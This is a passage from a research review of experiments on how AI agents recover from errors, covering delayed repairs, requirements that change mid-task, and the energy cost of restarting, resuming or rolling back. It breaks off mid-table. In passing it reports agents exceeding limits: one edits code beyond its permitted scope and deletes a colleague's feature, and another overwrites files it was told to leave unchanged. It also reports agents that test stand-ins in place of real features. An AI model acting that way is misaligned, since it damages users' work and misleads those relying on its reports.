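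Scout can also choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, keeping the attempt Scout rated highest solved 90.2% of tasks, compared with 84.3% when choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On the software benchmark, the gain was small, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and choosing with Gemini 3 Flash came within a percentage point of Scout's result.

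Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro amounts to about five tasks. Scout had also trained on runs from earlier Terminal-Bench tasks, and any overlap between the two sets would have helped it. Choosing a good attempt is a different skill from finding the step where a bad one went wrong. It requires paying for several attempts, but nobody has to know where the rejected ones failed.

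## Experiments that delay the repair on purpose

Errors found late in ordinary runs may be the harder ones, so records of those runs cannot isolate the effect of delay. In four 2026 studies of agents, the experimenters set the delay themselves. Two studies varied how long a mistake or a piece of false information stayed in a run before a repair could begin. The other two varied when a coding agent learned of a new requirement or a change in its surroundings, a related kind of delay that need not involve a mistake.

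All four studies mainly measured how often the agent ended with a correct result, not how many steps the repair took. The extra work can still be estimated from the success rate, because a delay that halves the rate doubles the average number of attempts per success.

### Agents that take over their own failed work

In the most direct of these experiments, Hu and colleagues built long office tasks by joining shorter ones, so that the result of one became an input to the next. The tasks ran on a simulated computer with up to 17 applications, such as email, a calendar and online shops. In one task, the agent had to order a trophy for every award category in a document. EvoCUA-32B, a model built to operate desktops, counted nine categories instead of ten and ordered nine trophies.

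A program had computed the correct value at every stage of each task, so the researchers could trace a failure back to its root cause. Six agents produced 619 failures, and human annotators checked the labels. Experts repaired any unrelated mistakes that came before the root cause, which left exactly one error. The team replayed each run, stopped it 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, and handed control back to the agent that had failed. The agent received the task and the record of its earlier steps, but no warning about the error. It had up to 100 more steps and three separate tries.

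The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three tries met every task requirement. The last row is the plain average of the six agents.

| Agent | 0 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
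| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 5.1 |

The average barely changes for delays of up to 15 steps, rises at 20 and falls at 25. Partial credit, the weighted share of requirements the agent met, is about as flat. Averaged over the agents, it was 30% with no delay and 26% with a delay of 25 steps.

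One reason the line is flat is that success was already very low when the agent took over right after its mistake (a delay of 0). Three of the six agents had success rates between 0% and 1.2%, so their rates could hardly fall further. GPT 5.5 solved 85% of the shorter source tasks from a clean start but only 20% of these cases at a delay of 0. That comparison exaggerates the error's harm, because the joined tasks are longer and the cases include only tasks that the agent had already failed.

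The small number of cases is another problem. GPT 5.5 accounted for 69 of the 2,250 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 for 139 and Kimi K3 for 175, each spread over six delays. Claude's 7.7% may be a single case out of 13. Some of GPT 5.5's rates, such as 20.1%, do not correspond to a whole number of cases out of so few, so they must involve some averaging. EvoCUA-32B had 613 cases, so its row is the most informative of those above zero. It shows a mild decline, from 6.4% to 2.3%, but the last figure represents at most five cases.

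The set of cases also changes with the delay, because Hu and colleagues skipped a delay if the original run had ended by then or if the error had already become explicit in the record. The number of cases fell from 602 at a delay of 0 to 231 at a delay of 25, and those 231 come from errors that stayed hidden for a long time. Such errors may be harder to notice at any delay, which would make the decline look steeper than it is. The saved material would make it possible to hold the errors fixed by following only these failures through all six delays.

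### Seeing the damage and losing its cause

Hu and colleagues also measured awareness, the share of runs in which the agent recognized a problem in the earlier work within its first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover. A model judged whether the agent had done so, and the problem did not have to be the exact one the annotators had marked. The table gives the percentages.

| Agent | 0 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
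|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 | 26.7 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 16.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 39.1 | 22.7 | 18.8 | 27.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 | 28.3 | 30.3 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.8 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| Average | 21.6 | 24.8 | 26.3 | 20.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

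Greater awareness of an error did not always lead to greater success. Claude Opus 4.8 was most aware at a delay of 5 steps, where it solved no tasks. Hu and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. As an error spreads through a task, its consequences become more visible, so the agent is more likely to notice that something is wrong. But the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so between a delay of 20 steps and one of 25, the screenshot of the mistake drops out of view and the agent has to work out the cause from its consequences.

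The results for GPT 5.5 and Claude fit this explanation. When the delay increased from 20 to 25 steps, their awareness rose by 5 and 8 points while their success fell by 7 and 8. Kimi K3 and EvoCUA-32B became both less aware and less successful, so only two of the four agents with any success to lose fit both parts of the explanation. The drop also looks large because GPT 5.5, Claude and Kimi K3 did best with a delay of 20 steps. Compared with a takeover right after the mistake, a delay of 25 steps lowered success by about one point for GPT 5.5 and two and a half for Kimi K3. The explanation is plausible, but a better test would keep the delay fixed and vary the number of screenshots.

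Noticing the error helped only a little. Averaged over the agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it did not, which works out to 6.4 and 8.2 attempts per success. All six agents did better when they noticed it, by between 0.4 and 6.3 percentage points. These rates are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because here a program checked the final state of single runs, while there a model judged success.

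Even this small advantage may not come from noticing the error, since an error that is easy to see may also be easy to repair. But the measure doesn't count agents that recognized the problem after their first three pieces of reasoning, which would hide some of the benefit. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem and then left the damaged files or records as they were, or repaired only some of the consequences. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) steered desktop agents off course. The agents rarely returned to an earlier, sound state by themselves, but did so more than ten times as often when explicitly told to restore a given state.

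Training a model on repaired errors improved its ability to notice errors more than its success rate. Hu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B continue from erroneous states with hints that named the wrong step and, if that failed, added the conflicting evidence and the affected data. A stronger model took over where Qwen never succeeded. The team kept only the continuations that the checking program accepted, removed the hints, and trained Qwen on the resulting 8,577 examples. On Qwen's own failures, average awareness of the error rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and average success from 0.2% to 1.9%. The same amount of training on successful runs raised them only to 23.6% and 0.3%, so most of the gain came from seeing errors repaired. The trained model also solved more of the source tasks from a clean start, 24.5% compared with 9.2%.

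The trained model is also useful because it succeeded often enough at short delays for a decline to be visible as the delay grew. The team gave it the failures of three agents, including its own untrained version, and its success rates were as follows.

| Whose failures it took over | 0 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
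| EvoCUA-32B | 12.7 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Between the shortest and longest delays, success fell by about half on Kimi K3's failures, by more than half on EvoCUA-32B's, and to zero on Qwen's. The cases differ from one delay to the next, and the decline on Kimi K3's failures is uneven. But together these three results are better evidence of a decline than the flat average of the six original agents, which was already too low to fall much.

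### Refreshing a wrong observation

Hu and colleagues left the agent to find its own error. An agent's framework can also start a repair without waiting for the agent to notice anything, but that repair can do damage. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the damage in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They tested Qwen3-14B, a small model, on ALFWorld, a simulated house where an agent does chores by typing commands and reading descriptions.

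The researchers first ran each task undisturbed. In a second run, a quarter of the way through, they replaced one description the agent received with the description from two actions earlier. The house stayed the same, so only the agent's information was wrong. After 0, 1, 2 or 4 further actions, they split the run into two copies with the same history. One copy continued as it was, while the other first received a refresh, an extra "look" command that returned an up-to-date description. They counted the refresh as rescuing the run if only the refreshed copy succeeded, and as harming it if only the other copy succeeded. They repeated the comparison in runs where the original description had been correct.

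For the 93 tasks that the model had solved undisturbed, an immediate refresh raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points after the outdated description and lowered it by 6.5 points after a correct one, a gap of 14 points. When the refresh was delayed by 1, 2 or 4 actions, the gap was 18, 15 and 14 points respectively. Over this short range, a later refresh was about as useful as an early one.

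The averages combine runs that the refresh rescued with runs that it harmed. With a delay of one action, the refresh after an outdated description rescued 15 runs and harmed 4. After a correct description, it turned six successes into failures and could not rescue any runs, because all of them would have succeeded without it. When Xiao and colleagues added the tasks that the model had failed undisturbed, for a total of 106 tasks, the refresh after an outdated description rescued 17 runs and harmed 10. The net gain was 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 16. A separate set of 100 tasks showed a gain of 4 points.

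Most of the benefit of a refresh remained even when the agent never saw the correct description. On 67 other tasks, with a delay of four actions, a full refresh raised success by 13.4 points, and a refresh whose result the agent never saw raised it by 10.4. The hidden refresh rescued eight of the ten runs that the full refresh rescued. Asking the agent to rethink its plan without a new look at the house added only 1.5 points, and asking it to do so after a correct description lowered success by 14.9. Xiao and colleagues do not establish why the hidden refresh helped. Perhaps any extra action changes what the model reads next, and that is enough to change how some runs turn out, for better or worse. If so, the flat result over delay partly reflects the effect of interruptions in general, not just repair.

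The delays were also too short for much work to build up on the error. An agent that acts on false information for four actions can waste at most four of its 64 allowed actions. Under the rework formula, there should be little difference between an early and a late refresh.

The bad description itself reduced success. On 75 further tasks with no refresh, the model succeeded 81% of the time when every description was correct, 72% when one was missing, 68% when one was a single action out of date, and 60% when one was two actions out of date. A missing description did less damage than an outdated one, presumably because the agent could tell that it was missing.

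Refreshing every run would therefore waste many good ones. Xiao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, after 1, 2 and 4 actions, whether a refresh would help. It refreshed 16% of the runs, rescued 11 and harmed 2, and raised overall success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It did not refresh any run whose descriptions were correct. A detector that only looked for suspicious descriptions, and refreshed about as often, rescued 6 runs and harmed none. The difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance.

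### Requirements that arrive late

A coding agent can also get information late through no fault of its own. Suppose a user of a drawing program asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connectors to move when someone drags a shape. The agent has to go back to finished code, as it would after finding an old error. But the first version was right when the agent wrote it, and the user has said what is missing, so the agent doesn't have to search for an original error.

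Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models the same 61 programming tasks in three ways. All the models worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. In the first arm, the agent received all the requirements at the start and had one session to meet them. In the second, it received them in two to eight stages, with one response per stage. In the third, the requirements also came in stages, but after each response a model reported up to two visible failures, and the agent could revise its work at most twice before the next stage. The final requirements and tests were the same in every arm.

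| | Everything at the start | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| Tokens per run | 6.9 million | 12.1 million | 17.8 million |
| Tokens per completed task | 17.0 million | 23.4 million | 27.8 million |

Agents completed more tasks when some requirements came late. This doesn't show that lateness helps, because agents in the staged arms also had more responses and a smaller job in each. No later stage withdrew an earlier requirement, so agents had to extend their work and keep it compatible but never had to discard work the user no longer wanted.

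The extra success took more tokens. Tokens used per completed task, counting those spent on failures, rose by 38% when requirements came in stages and by 64% when failure reports came too. The change varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra used 2.6 million tokens per completed task with everything at the start and 12.3 million with failure reports, nearly five times as many, while Grok 4.6 used slightly fewer with reports than with everything at the start. Some of the extra tokens went to rereading a longer conversation and some to additional responses, but Feng and colleagues do not separate the two.

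The reports arrived right after the response that failed, but they rarely led to a complete repair. In the arm with reports, agents received an average of 2.3 messages per task with new requirements and 2.4 with failures. Of 733 stages that failed at first, agents repaired 95 (13%) after the first report and another 18 (3% of the rest) after the second, or 15.4% in all. The second report probably led to fewer repairs because agents had already fixed the easier failures.

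This low rate should be interpreted with caution because one unrepaired failure could be counted several times. A stage passed only if every requirement up to that point worked, so a single failure could make every later stage of the task fail too. Nine tasks written mainly in TypeScript account for 354 of the 733 failed stages but only 14 of the repairs. In the other tasks, agents repaired 26% of the failed stages.

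The reports also explain less of the rise in success than it first appears. In 119 cases, a model completed a task in the arm with reports but failed it in the arm with stages alone. In 28 cases, it failed with reports and succeeded with stages alone. In 57 of the 119, the successful run had never received a failure report, so the difference must come from chance variation between runs.

In one run, an error kept causing failures after it was discovered. Grok 4.6 was extending a chat program called NextChat and repaired its first stage after a report. While revising the second, it introduced an error that stopped the program from running properly. The error remained while the agent added profile, launch, status and theme features in the other four stages, and only one of the six requirements worked at the end. Feng and colleagues reviewed all 263 final failures in the arm with reports and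 found that in 140 the agent had carried a known problem forward. In three quarters of the failures, the agent had not tested the feature as a user would use it, or had tested a stand-in.

### A change partway through the work

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied when a change occurred during a coding task and kept everything before the change the same. The researchers let a coding agent begin a task, saved its state, and restored that state twice. One copy carried on undisturbed, while the other faced a relevant change, such as a colleague editing the same code, a running process stopping, or the user revising the goal. The 120 scenarios cover 12 kinds of change, each at nine points from 10% to 90% of the way through the task, and 17 systems attempted all of them.

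All 17 systems succeeded less often after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded in 67.4% of the undisturbed copies and 24.8% of the changed ones. Huang and colleagues studied timing with paired success, which counts a case if the agent succeeds in both copies or finishes the task before the change is due. The last column of the table compares the latest three positions of the change with the earliest three, for the systems whose figures they report.

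| System | Success, undisturbed | Success after a change | Paired success, late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | −20.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | −15.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | −12.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | −11.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 8.6% | +1.6 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | +2.2 points |
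| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19.5% | 6.8% | +3.0 points |

This is a steep fall for GPT-6 Astra, whose paired success averaged 20.3% over all nine positions. If its rate at the middle three positions was halfway between the early and late rates, it dropped from about 30% to about 10%, so each success took about three times as many attempts. The rises in the weaker systems may be noise. Each group of three positions contains 360 cases per system, and at a success rate of 7%, chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference between groups. The weaker systems' success rates also had little room to fall, as was true of most of the agents that Hu and colleagues tested.

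Huang and colleagues set the positions using a reference solution for each scenario. Each position is a percentage of the reference actions that come before the first action that depends on the change. If there are 20 of these earlier actions, a position of 90% means that the change arrives after the agent has taken 18 actions of its own, however much of the task it has completed by then. In the reference solution, even the latest change therefore comes before any work that it would spoil. An agent that works in a different order may have more to undo. A strong agent may also have done more by its eighteenth action than a weak one, which could be why the strong systems lost the most. The study has no data on how much work each agent had to discard.

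The token allowance may also have lowered success when the change came late. Each copy had a million tokens after the change, counting all the text the model reread at every call. A longer history uses up the allowance faster, so a late change left the agent fewer actions to respond. In a separate test with five weaker systems, each doubling of the allowance up to 4 million added 0.8 to 2.7 points to paired success, and further increases added almost nothing. That test did not include the four systems with the steepest falls.

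The agents' old beliefs also appear to have hurt their performance. With the same five systems, Huang and colleagues added a notice of the change, then a reading of the current state, and then removed all conversation from before the change. The three steps together raised paired success by 6 to 9 points, and removing the old conversation brought the largest gain in four of the five systems. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who attribute failure partly to the loss of earlier screenshots. The results may differ because an agent that has an accurate account of the present can do without its history, which may only mislead it, while an agent that only suspects an error needs the history to find the source.

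Corrective feedback, in which new evidence overturns something the agent believed or built, is the kind of change that most resembles a late-found error. Huang and colleagues describe two such cases in detail. In both, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in the undisturbed copy of the task and failed in the changed one. In the case on the scikit-learn library, its code passed the original tests, but it failed because it had edited the code without looking at the corrected evidence again and because the edit went beyond the permitted scope.

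Rules like these make the benchmark strict, and code that fails under them is not always broken. In one case on the Django web framework, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests but had deleted a feature that a colleague had just added. For two of the 12 kinds of change, no system had any paired success at any position, so timing could make no difference there. The timing figures pool all the kinds, so they don't show how steep the fall is for corrective feedback alone.

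### How steep the measured curves are

The next table converts the results to one unit, the number of attempts needed per success. A ratio of 2 means the agent needs twice as many attempts after the longest delay as after the shortest.

| Experiment | Success, shortest delay | Success, longest delay | Ratio of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, average of six agents, up to 25 steps | 6.7% | 5.1% | 1.3 |
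| Hu and colleagues, trained model on EvoCUA-32B's failures, up to 25 steps | 12.7% | 5.4% | 2.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, all requirements at the start against stages | 40.3% | 51.6% | 0.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, early against late changes | about 30% | about 10% | about 3 |

The experiment by Xiao and colleagues does not fit the table because it measured the gain from a refresh rather than the chance of success at each delay. Its curve is flat, while the others range from a threefold rise to a slight fall. The fall, in Feng and colleagues' data, becomes a rise when measured in tokens, because each completed task used 1.4 times as many tokens when its requirements came in stages.

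Counting attempts leaves out the rework within each one, which also grows with delay. Hu and colleagues assumed 58 steps after each takeover when they estimated running times. If half of the 25 steps taken since the error depended on it, redoing them would add about 12 steps to a late attempt, or a fifth of its length. With 2.4 times as many attempts, the trained model would then need, as a rough estimate, just under three times as many steps per success after a late repair as after an early one. If all 25 steps depended on the error, it would need about 3.4 times as many.

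Boehm's charts show the cost of a fix rising 40 to 100 times, but over delays of months. The longest delay in these experiments is 25 steps, which may take an agent only a few minutes. A delay of several hundred steps would leave far more work to redo, but the success rates at 25 steps are too uneven to extrapolate that far.

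## Restarting, resuming or rolling back after early and late failures

The experiments on delay measured how many attempts an agent needs per success. The resources each attempt uses depend on how much finished work the agent discards. After a failure, the agent's framework can restart the task from the beginning, resume from the present state, or roll back to a saved state in between. Panigrahy and colleagues compared these options by the energy used per correct result.

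### Eight ways to recover from a failed call

The study used 30 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a user makes a series of requests and the agent meets them by calling tools. One task has six requests about a road trip, from looking up zip codes to starting the car's engine, and needs 18 model calls and 13 tool calls. The model was Qwen3 30B, a fairly small open model. The researchers kept only tasks that the model had solved in all three undisturbed runs, so most wrong results come from the failure or the recovery.

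They interrupted each run once with a temporary failure. The model's reply was malformed, a rate limit blocked a request, a tool returned an error, or a tool timed out. Early failures hit the second model call or second tool call, and late ones came about 70% of the way through. The agent then recovered in one of four ways:

| Recovery | What stays in the conversation | State of the tools' data |
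|---|---|---|
| Restart | Only the first request | As at the start of the task |
| Rollback | Everything before the interrupted request | As at the start of that request |
| Resume | Everything, plus an error notice | As it is now |
| Grounded resume | Everything, plus an error notice that describes the tools' data | As it is now |

Each of the four came in two versions, one that kept the server's cache of already processed text and one that cleared it. That makes eight options and 1,920 interrupted runs. The figures below are for the versions that kept the cache, unless noted otherwise.

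### Why failed runs count

These are the results for the 30 tasks after a late tool error, in joules (J):

| | Restart | Resume | Grounded resume | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Energy per run | 1,711 J | 1,208 J | 1,337 J | 1,295 J |
| Energy per correct result | 1,833 J | 1,510 J | 1,543 J | 1,439 J |

Resuming used the least energy per run, but six of the 30 resumed runs ended with a wrong result. Including the energy used by those six, resuming took 1,510 J per correct result. Rollback used 7% more energy per run than resuming but 5% less per correct result, because only three rollback runs failed.

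Energy per successful goal is also the average energy needed for one correct result if someone reruns each failed task until it succeeds, and every attempt uses the same energy and has the same chance of success. The measure assumes that someone notices wrong results, and it leaves out any harm from those that go unnoticed.

Three extra successes in 30 is a small difference. For late tool errors and timeouts combined, rollback used 3.6% less energy per correct result than resuming, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 24.5% less to 21% more.

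### When restarting is cheaper

Panigrahy and colleagues derive a condition for choosing between restarting and resuming. S is again the energy used before the failure, and E is the energy a restarted run uses from beginning to end. pR is the chance that a restarted run ends correctly, and pK is the same chance for a resumed run.

A restarted run uses S + E in total because it does the finished work twice. Its energy per correct result is (S + E)/pR.

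A resumed run still has to do the unfinished work, estimated in the model at E − S. Resumed runs in the experiments used more than that, by an amount Δ. The total energy is therefore S + (E − S) + Δ = E + Δ, and the energy per correct result is (E + Δ)/pK.

Restarting is therefore cheaper when (S + E)/pR < (E + Δ)/pK. Multiplying both sides by pR and subtracting E gives

S < (pR/pK − 1)E + (pR/pK)Δ

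The left side is the loss from discarding the finished work. The first term on the right is the value of succeeding more often, and the second is the value of avoiding the excess energy. If both recoveries succeed equally often, the first term is zero and the condition simplifies to S < Δ.

The paper gives only ranges for S, 160 to 270 J for early failures and 670 to 760 J for late ones. The next table uses assumed values of 250 J for early tool errors and 700 J for late ones. The other values are calculated from the measured energy per run and success counts.

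| | Early tool error | Late tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Energy already used, S | 250 J | 700 J |
| Energy of a restarted attempt, E | 1,017 J | 1,011 J |
| Excess energy of resuming, Δ | 231 J | 197 J |
| Correct after restarting | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Correct after resuming | 22 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| First term, (pR/pK − 1)E | 277 J | 169 J |
| Second term, (pR/pK)Δ | 294 J | 230 J |
| Sum of the two terms | 571 J | 398 J |

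After the early error, restarting uses less energy than resuming, because the 250 J already used is less than 571 J. After the late error, resuming uses less, because 700 J is more than 398 J. The exact choice of S does not affect either result, since raising S by 10 J also raises the sum by 10 J. If the balance shifted evenly between the two points, both recoveries would use the same energy at roughly 480 J, a little before the middle of the run, but this is a guess from only two positions. The condition only rearranges energy figures measured in the same runs, so a developer who wants to use it in advance has to estimate its terms first.

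Over all four types of failure, after early failures, restarting used 22% less energy per correct result than resuming (confidence interval 9% to 35%). Restarting produced 112 correct runs out of 120, and resuming produced 91. After late failures, resuming used 24% less energy per correct result than restarting (confidence interval 10% to 36%).

Resumed runs failed surprisingly often, given that the interruption was temporary and left the tools' data intact. Panigrahy and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but they cite experiments in which small models became more likely to repeat a failed call after seeing it and its error message. The record of the failure may therefore itself mislead the agent.

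### Repeating only the interrupted request

Of the eight options, rollback used the least energy per correct result after both early and late tool failures. After early failures, it used 22.5% less than resuming and 2.9% less than restarting. After late failures, it used 20.2% less than restarting and 3.6% less than resuming. The two larger savings were clear, but the two smaller ones were within the variation between tasks.

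A rollback repeats only the finished part of the interrupted request. If T is the energy of that part, the run's total is E + T under the same simplified model. At equal success rates, rollback uses less energy than restarting whenever T is smaller than S, which is true once the agent has finished at least one request. In the rework formula, saving the state at the start of each request limits how much work a failure can waste, however long the run has lasted.

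After failures on the model's side, another recovery method used less energy than rollback. After an early malformed reply, restarting used 1,319 J per correct result and rollback used 1,437 J. After a late one, resuming used 1,334 J and rollback used 1,561 J. But a framework that had to use one recovery method for every failure would do best with rollback, which used on average 6.5% more energy than the lowest-energy option for each failure, compared with 15.2% for resuming and 18.7% for restarting. When the researchers fitted a rule to choose a recovery method for each failure on new tasks, it chose rollback in 98 of 111 cases.

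The ranking may not carry over to other models. Resuming was the cheapest of the three recovery methods tested after late tool failures, with Mistral Small 3.2 on eight tasks and gpt-oss 20B on twelve.

Long runs could also change the ranking. Keeping the cache cut the number of prompt tokens the model had to process from scratch by 86% but saved only 8% of the recovery energy, because these conversations never exceeded 7,333 tokens. In a separate test of single calls, a cached call used 54% as much energy as an uncached one at about 4,000 tokens, but only 10% as much near 32,000.

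### Late failure and late discovery

In all the main experiments, the agent learns of the failure immediately, and the failed call damages nothing. "Late" refers to when the failure occurs in the run. The study therefore measures the effect of losing progress and provides little evidence about errors that stay hidden. Its tasks are also short, with 14 to 31 calls each, and the model could already solve them reliably.

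The condition still helps in thinking about hidden errors. If an agent resumes while bad data remain in its files, its chance of success after resuming, pK, will probably be lower. With the late figures in the table, restarting uses less energy than resuming once pK falls below about 66%, even though the agent has to discard 700 J of work.

A small side experiment suggests how far pK might fall. The researchers changed an argument of a tool call so that the tool accepted a wrong action without an error message. When this happened early, 3 of 13 resumed runs ended correctly, compared with 12 of 13 restarted runs. The two groups are not the same 13 tasks, because the researchers excluded runs in which the agent corrected itself, and did so separately for resumed and restarted runs. Even so, the gap is much wider than after failures that came with an error notice.

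### Rolling back in longer tasks

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested rollback on longer work. Their system saves the conversation and files throughout a run. A stuck agent can return to an earlier saved state of its choice and continue with a written summary of what went wrong. They tested the system on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it always continued from its current state and 87.8% when it could rewind.

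On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent solved 78.7% of the tasks by continuing, 70.8% by restarting with notes from earlier attempts, and 83.1% by rewinding. On the engineering assignments, rewinding had a modest advantage on tasks with short runs and a much larger one on the rest. This is consistent with rewinding helping mainly by undoing damage while keeping most of the finished work.

The three strategies led to different results on an assignment in which the agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and build a catalog of image files, leaving six deliberately broken files unchanged. In all three cases the agent repaired the library correctly. The agent that always continued then ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. It could not recreate them exactly, so it met nine of the ten requirements. The agent that restarted got the files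 back each time but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. The agent that rewound went back to just before it had run the catalog program, changed the setting and met all ten.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had become stuck and copied the exact state of each. Continuing from the copies solved 8%, and rewinding solved 30%. The comparison somewhat favors rewinding, because the researchers chose runs in which continuing had already failed. They also set no limit on steps or tokens, so the success rates don't show how many steps or tokens each success took.

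### How far back to go

If a tool returns an error, the location of the failure is known and the framework can return to just before it. If the origin is unknown, any choice of restart point is a guess. Going back too far discards sound work, and not going back far enough leaves the error in place.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, make the guess in two stages. A model reviews the run every few steps, or when the agent asks for help. If it decides the agent should go back, a second prompt marks a range of steps that probably contains the cause. A third compares short descriptions of the saved states in that range and picks the latest one without the obstacle. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 76.8% of tasks with this method and 67.9% with no recovery method. The method also succeeded more often and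 took fewer steps than always restarting or choosing a saved state in one stage.

Frequent rollbacks can hurt performance. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per task and succeeded on only 53.5% of tasks, well below the agent with no recovery method. The two-stage method rolled back less than once per task on average.

Neither method gives the probability that the agent has gone back far enough. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) address this in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*. (This is a different Feng from the one who led the study of evolving requirements.) For a failed run, their method finds an unbroken range of steps that is guaranteed to contain the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The framework then rolls back to the first step in the range.

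First, a model scores each step by how likely it is to be the decisive error. In one version, a program then removes steps from the beginning of the run until the total score of the remaining steps falls to a threshold. The steps that remain are the range. The threshold comes from failed runs whose decisive error is already known. For each of these runs, the program finds the lowest threshold that would have kept the known error in the range.

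Suppose there are 99 such runs and the target is 80%. The program uses the 80th smallest of the 99 values. If a new run is similar to the old ones, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is an 80% chance that it is among the lowest 80, which means the range contains the error. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor. Better scores also did little to shorten the range in this version. Its length depended mostly on where in the run the errors tended to fall.

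In practice the range was very long. On 184 real failed runs, where the decisive errors tended to come early, this version removed only 12% of the steps on average with a target of 80%. Rolling back to the start of the range would therefore redo 88% of the run. Removing steps from the end instead cut 31%, but that range always starts at step 1, so rolling back to its start means restarting the run.

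Feng and colleagues tested actual rollbacks on failed attempts at math word problems. The attempts averaged only 8.5 steps, and the team had planted the errors and trained a model to find them.

| Where most of the errors were | Solved after rollback to the range | Solved after rollback to the single likeliest step |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 77% | 76% |
| Middle | 68% | 67% |
| Late | 75% | 71% |

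The differences could be due to chance. In the group with mostly early errors, the guaranteed range redid 90% of the steps, and the single guess redid 83%. There is no comparison with a full restart, which would have redone only a few more steps in runs this short. The method also assumes that each failed run has one decisive error, but Rahman and colleagues found no such error in about 43% of their failed runs.

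### Redoing only what depended on the error

A rollback discards everything after the chosen state, including work unrelated to the error. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* describes a more selective repair for agents that keep long-term memories. Its framework records which memories and observations each step relied on as the agent works. Once someone has identified a faulty memory, a program follows these links forward from it. The program keeps any step that also has support from an unaffected source and redoes the remaining affected steps that the final answer needs. It does not change later steps that did not rely on the memory.

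The paper compares this repair with two others on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Because a repair could fail later, the researchers reran the user's last request with the repaired memory. The last column divides the number of calls by the share of cases that were right both times, so failed cases raise the figure, as failed runs raise energy per successful goal.

| Repair | Right answer after repair | Share of those wrong when rerun | Model calls per case | Calls per lasting repair |
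|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo only dependent steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Redo every step that can be redone | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 30.8 |

Selective repair needed the fewest calls even when only lasting repairs are counted, although its answers went wrong again more often. It needed about a quarter as many calls as redoing everything. All three methods started with the faulty memory already identified, so these figures leave out the search for the error, which is often the harder part. Selective repair also depends on a complete record of what each step used. Retinraj found that a record of what an agent read can omit alternatives it never looked at, and one of these may be the right choice once a fact changes.

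### How many calls a correction takes

If an agent knows exactly what went wrong, the repair can be very short. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated customer service, BFCL tasks and everyday apps. They saved the state right after each error and had 12 models continue from it, with four levels of help. The table gives the averages across the models.

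| What the agent learned | Corrected the error | Completed the whole recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| That an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% |
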